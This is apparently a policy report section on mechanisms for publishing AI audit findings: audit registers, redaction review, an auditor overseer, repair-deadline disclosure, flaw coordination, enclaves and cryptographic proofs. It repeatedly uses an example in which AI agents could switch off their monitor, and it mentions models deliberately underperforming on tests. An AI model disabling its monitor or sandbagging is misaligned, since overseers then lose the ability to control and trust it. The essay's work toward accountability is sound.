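Readers can notice that an audit's card is missing only if they know the audit took place. Medicine faced this problem with drug trials. Companies seeking approval for a drug must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about their trials, whatever the results. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used the agency's records to trace 74 trials of antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective, and three were published as the FDA had judged them. As a result, almost every trial in the journals appeared to have succeeded.

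A register for AI audits could work the same way. The auditor and the developer would each file an entry before the auditor gets any access, giving their names, the start date, the general subject and the planned end. A public body would post the entry immediately. When the work ended, either side could mark it as completed or abandoned and link to the card. If nothing appeared within, say, 60 days of the planned end, the entry would automatically change to "overdue". The register would hold no findings, so a thief would gain nothing from it, and no official would have to decide whether to release anything.

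The entry could include a sealed copy of the auditor's plan. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to fix their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. If the auditor unsealed the plan after the audit, readers could tell whether it had dropped a question that produced an awkward answer.

The obvious way to evade a register is to call the audit something else. OpenAI could describe Goodfire's assignment as research and register nothing. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover any outsider who examines safety using non-public information, whatever the contract calls the work. A developer could also have its own staff rehearse the audit and hire an outsider only once it expected to pass. Making every audit visible also gives companies less reason to volunteer for one, as the earlier calculation of silent developers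 showed, so a register is safest where the law already requires audits.

A deadline also needs someone to enforce it. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues checked 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to post results on the US government's public register within a year. Only 41% had done so on time, and the government had never imposed the fines the law allowed. But DeVito's team could use the register to count the missing results because it listed the trials. California's registry under AB 1405 will list auditors but not audits, so legislators would have to add an entry for each audit to allow a similar count.

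### A neutral reviewer for redactions

The register would show that the audit of the monitoring system took place. The developer might then publish a report with the main finding blacked out, arguing that attackers could use it. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over such redactions to arbitration, and the Financial Express writer would give them to a reviewer with security expertise.

Neither proposal sets out a procedure, but a simple one could work. The developer would mark the passages it wanted removed and give a reason for each. The auditor would accept or contest each request. The reviewer would read only the disputed passages, under a confidentiality agreement, and rule within two weeks. Meanwhile, the report would be published with a note wherever a passage was in dispute, so the developer couldn't delay the rest by disputing one passage.

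The reviewer could also ask the developer and the auditor for their preferred wording and choose one of the two, as arbitrators do in baseball salary disputes. The developer might propose "the monitoring system had some limitations", while the auditor might propose "agents could disable the monitoring system". The developer would probably lose with wording that vague, so it would have a reason to propose something more honest.

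US government secrecy offers a precedent. When an agency refuses to declassify a document, the person who asked for it can eventually appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. The panel has released at least some further text in most of the documents it has decided, which suggests that organisations often redact more than an outsider thinks necessary. But some appeals take years, and a panel that slow would be useless for a model that the developer plans to replace in six months.

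Arbitration starts only when an auditor objects, and an auditor that hopes for more work from the developer may not object. To address this, reviewers could check a random sample of undisputed redactions. They also need an income that doesn't depend on the developer, since a company that appears before the same arbitrator every year has an advantage over a small non-profit that appears once.

### An overseer for auditors

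Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" to write standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A government would have final approval of the standards, but the non-profit could pay more than government salaries to attract people who understand the technology.

The body could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. If the second auditor found a problem the first had missed, such as agents being able to switch off their monitor, the body would investigate the first auditor. Comparing the two audits is also needed to tell whether differences between published reports come from the developers or from their auditors.

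The overseer would also maintain the public tracker that Brundage and colleagues propose, updating each company's entry whenever something important changed. If a developer replaced its monitor, customers could then see that a conclusion about the old one had lapsed, even if they hadn't noticed the replacement. The overseer would need a legal right to the information, or at least the developers' agreement, because otherwise a company could stop sending updates.

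Such a body could fall under the control of the industry, the auditors or a single government. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues suggest funding it from several sources, appointing many board members from outside AI and auditing, and giving more than one government a say in appointing and removing them. These precautions are sensible, but governments that compete over AI may struggle to agree on a board. A shortage of auditors may also make the overseer hesitate to withdraw accreditation, even when it has good reason. If only five organisations can examine a frontier developer, withdrawing accreditation from one removes a fifth of the supply.

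The overseer would judge auditors after the developer had picked them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that a common fund select and pay the assessors instead. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels used in the paper. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would rotate the assessors after a set period.

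Koivula and Tlaie don't say who would decide what is published. But their proposed fund could put the same publication terms in every contract, and a developer couldn't punish a critical auditor by hiring another. Gujarat's reformed audit system also paid auditors from a central pool, though the regulator there could compel plants to take part. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial money, so the audited companies could stop paying if they disliked the reports, unless a law required them to contribute.

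### Publication only if the fault remains

Brundage and colleagues model their overseer on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after auditors failed to stop frauds at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its most interesting rule for AI makes publication of a criticism depend on what the audit firm does about it.

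The board's inspectors examine a firm's quality controls (how it trains, supervises and checks its staff) and a sample of its audits. The board soon publishes the faults it found in particular audits, without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of quality controls private, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and state regulators receive the whole report. The firm then has 12 months to deal with each criticism to the board's satisfaction. If it doesn't, the board publishes the criticism, unless the firm persuades the SEC to overrule the board. The law also keeps the board's inspection documents out of private lawsuits, which addresses much of the fear that a finding will be used as evidence in court.

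The delay can be long. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte from a report it had issued in May 2008. This was the first time it had published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms.

Research suggests that audit firms can lose business when criticism of them is made public. Albert Nagy found in 2014 that firms lost market share after the board released criticisms of their quality controls. Nearly all the firms whose criticisms had been released by then were small, and some of their clients may have been leaving anyway because they had noticed the same weaknesses. In 2015, Jeff Boone and colleagues studied a different kind of sanction, a public disciplinary order against Deloitte in 2007. Over the next three years, Deloitte had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than its largest rivals did, but its audits didn't measurably improve.

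Clients seem to care less about the part of the report that the board always publishes. Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another and published an overall verdict along with any weaknesses in quality control, and clients responded to the verdicts. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in 2010 that clients didn't respond to the board's public reports, and concluded that outsiders knew less about differences between firms than they had under the old system. The board's inspectors were more independent than the old reviewers, but the board withheld the information that clients had found most useful.

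For AI, the same rule could apply to auditors or to developers. In the monitoring case, an overseer would receive the finding and give the developer a deadline, perhaps 30 days for a dangerous fault and 90 for an ordinary one. Twelve months would be too long because the company might release and retire a model in that time. The auditor would test the repair. If agents could still switch off the monitor, the finding would become public automatically, so no one would have to decide whether to embarrass the company.

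This gives a developer a strong reason to fix its faults and a fairly weak reason to hide them from the auditor. But customers who use the agents during those 30 days don't know about the risk, and if the developer meets the deadline, they never find out. Outsiders also can't tell whether the overseer accepted a poor repair. Publishing the number and severity of open findings from the start, as in the repair list described earlier for tiered disclosure, would reduce both problems without revealing what the faults are.

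The PCAOB's confidential inspection plans have also leaked. KPMG hired former employees of the board and obtained lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which allowed staff to revise their files in advance. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in internal exams. A developer that learned which of its models an overseer planned to re-examine could similarly revise its records beforehand.

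The board's recent history raises doubts about its independence. The SEC appoints its members, can remove them and approves its budget. In 2021 and 2025, a change of president led to a change of chair. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision didn't survive in the Senate. The board entered 2026 with a budget about 9% smaller, and in January the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members. An AI overseer that had just published damaging findings about a politically favoured company could expect similar pressure.

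### Flaws that several developers share

If one developer's agents can disable their monitor, another developer's agents may be able to as well. Setting a repair deadline for only one company would leave the others exposed, and publishing the finding would help attackers locate the weakness.

A 2025 proposal by 34 researchers and practitioners, summarised by Longpre and Appel in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, would create a Disclosure Coordination Center. Whoever finds a flaw would send the centre a standard report covering the affected system, how to reproduce the flaw and, where relevant, how often it occurs. The centre would identify other developers who may have the same flaw and send the report to them, to companies that host the models or build products on them, and to government agencies. It would set a deadline for repairs, consider requests for more time,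 and then publish the report.

The proposal is mainly for independent researchers who test products without a contract. They often don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one of several affected companies. For this reason, Longpre and Appel also ask developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. An auditor inside a company could use the centre only if its contract included the exception for safety lessons described earlier.

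Software security offers a rough precedent. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after it receives the report, whether or not the maker has a fix. AI developers may need longer because they may have to retrain a model, which can create new faults.

The choice of whom to warn can be unfair. In 2017 researchers told Intel about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most modern processors. Intel and other large technology companies worked on repairs in secret for about six months, while smaller cloud providers learned of the flaws from the news in January 2018. Intel hadn't told the US government's computer emergency team either. A centre for AI could also fail to warn smaller developers if it relied on the members of the Frontier Model Forum to decide who counted as a developer. The centre would also need excellent security, because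 it would hold details of unrepaired flaws in many companies' models.

The important difference between the centre and the Forum's existing exchange is that the public would eventually see the report. Like the exchange, the centre wouldn't help with a finding about one company's own conduct.

### Tests inside secure hardware

Technical methods could avoid some disputes over secrecy by letting outsiders check a result without seeing the evidence. One method uses a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit designed around one.

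The chip signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and the developer and auditor both check this statement. The developer then sends its model and the auditor sends its test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, which it signs together with digital fingerprints of the model and the test and posts to a public log. Later, a customer can check that the model answering its questions has the same fingerprint as the tested model.

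In this design, the result goes to the log automatically, so neither party decides whether to publish it. This is an advantage over a contract. But the developer could first run a similar test privately and submit the model only if it expected a good score.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. Their enclave had no graphics chip, so the model produced only 1.8 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They expected that secure graphics chips could cut the overhead to about fivefold.

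Two other trials have used such chips. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, in which an open-source model stood in for Anthropic's own. In August 2026 Google let outsiders test one of its proprietary models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the evaluators as AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call the exercise double-blind because the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see their questions.

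This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the auditor's questions. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model from 2025, and the test ran on Google's own cloud, so a sceptical evaluator would want another operator to repeat it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting held by the research groups FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, notes that enclave users must trust the chip's designer and maker. Enclaves also offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access, and they usually aren't practical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

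### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each reply showing that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof, and a false one has a negligible chance of passing.

Until recently this was far too slow for large models. In November 2026 Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, only about 17 billion of them active for any one token. One high-end graphics chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary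 computer can check it in around 20 seconds. Generating the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

FlashProve still has serious limits. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, while an AI agent may work through millions. FlashProve also covers a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token. Commercial models usually do neither, so their replies could differ from the ones the proof covers.

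A rival system can prove longer texts but doesn't keep the weights secret. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one chip, at a cost of 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving an audit test of 10,000 such sequences would cost about $640, though it would take one chip nearly 11 days and produce more than a terabyte of proofs. Each proof leaks a little information about the model, which doesn't matter if its weights are already open. For a closed model, Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so the developer could safely allow that test only once.

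Sable's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original model 86.3% of the time. It did almost as well as the original on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but it could still behave differently in a rare, dangerous situation. Customers could rely on the proof only if they used the whole-number version too.

Either technology could help customers with a narrow task, checking that the developer hadn't quietly replaced the model the auditor tested. The auditor could record that model's fingerprint, and the audit's conclusion would in effect lapse as soon as the fingerprint changed. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and intends the results to inform voluntary standards.

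But no proof of this kind shows that the auditor asked good questions, that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, or that the developer isn't running another model with fewer safeguards internally. In the monitoring case, the fault lies partly in ordinary software around the model and partly in what staff did when an alert stopped. A proof about the model's replies would cover neither, so an auditor would still have to read the logs and talk to the engineers.

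### Comparing and combining the designs

The ratings in the table are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these designs on frontier developers.

| Design | Incentive to disclose | Equal treatment | Protection of secrets | Usefulness to the public | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard summary | Weak, because a developer can refuse permission | Good, because readers can compare access | Strong | High for experts, moderate for others | Not needed, but would stop refusals |
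| Register of audits begun | Strong if audits are compulsory | Good if every developer must take part | Strong, since it holds no findings | Moderate, because it shows only what is missing | Needed to cover every developer |
| Neutral reviewer | Moderate, because improper redactions fail | Good if the same reviewers serve everyone | Good if the reviewers are secure | High in disputed cases | Not needed if the contract provides for it |
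| Oversight body and tracker | Moderate | Strong, because it can repeat audits | Moderate, since it may hold many reports | High if it stays up to date | Needed for compulsory powers |
| Publication if unrepaired | Strong for repairs, weaker for disclosure | Good if the deadlines are equal | Strong until the deadline | Low before the deadline, high after it | Needed to keep findings out of lawsuits |
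| Coordinated flaw release | Moderate, because publication follows a delay | Good if small developers get warnings too | Moderate, since many people see the report | High, but late | Not needed, though legal protection for researchers would help |
| Secure-hardware tests | Moderate, because results can post automatically | Good if all take the same test | Strong if the hardware is trustworthy | Limited to a score | Not needed |
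| Cryptographic proofs | Weak | Good if all developers use them | Strong only if the proof hides the weights | Limited to confirming which model replied | Not needed |

Most of the designs can be combined because they govern different stages of an audit. A developer and an auditor could agree today to announce the audit when it starts, run sensitive tests in an enclave and send disputed redactions to a named reviewer. They could also agree that the auditor will publish a card within 30 days of finishing, and will publish any serious fault that the developer hasn't repaired by a set date. OpenAI's November agreements already include a protocol for disputes and another for delaying publication, so this would extend existing practice.

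Illinois will require a redacted report within 30 days, so keeping every finding private until a repair deadline would give the public less information than the statute does. The deadline should apply only to details that the developer has good grounds to redact. A coordination centre also needs to tell rival developers about shared flaws before the public learns of them, and antitrust lawyers will be more comfortable if an independent body does this than if the developers exchange findings directly.

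Contracts can't bind a developer that refuses to sign, and that developer may have the most to hide. Only legislation can require every large developer to register its audits, give an overseer the power to demand documents, or protect unpublished findings from private lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would provide part of this system by licensing verification organisations and requiring that their full reports go to an Under Secretary. Congress would still have to add a public register and a neutral check on redactions. Illinois could add both to its own law before the first audits in 2028, unless a federal statute prevented it.
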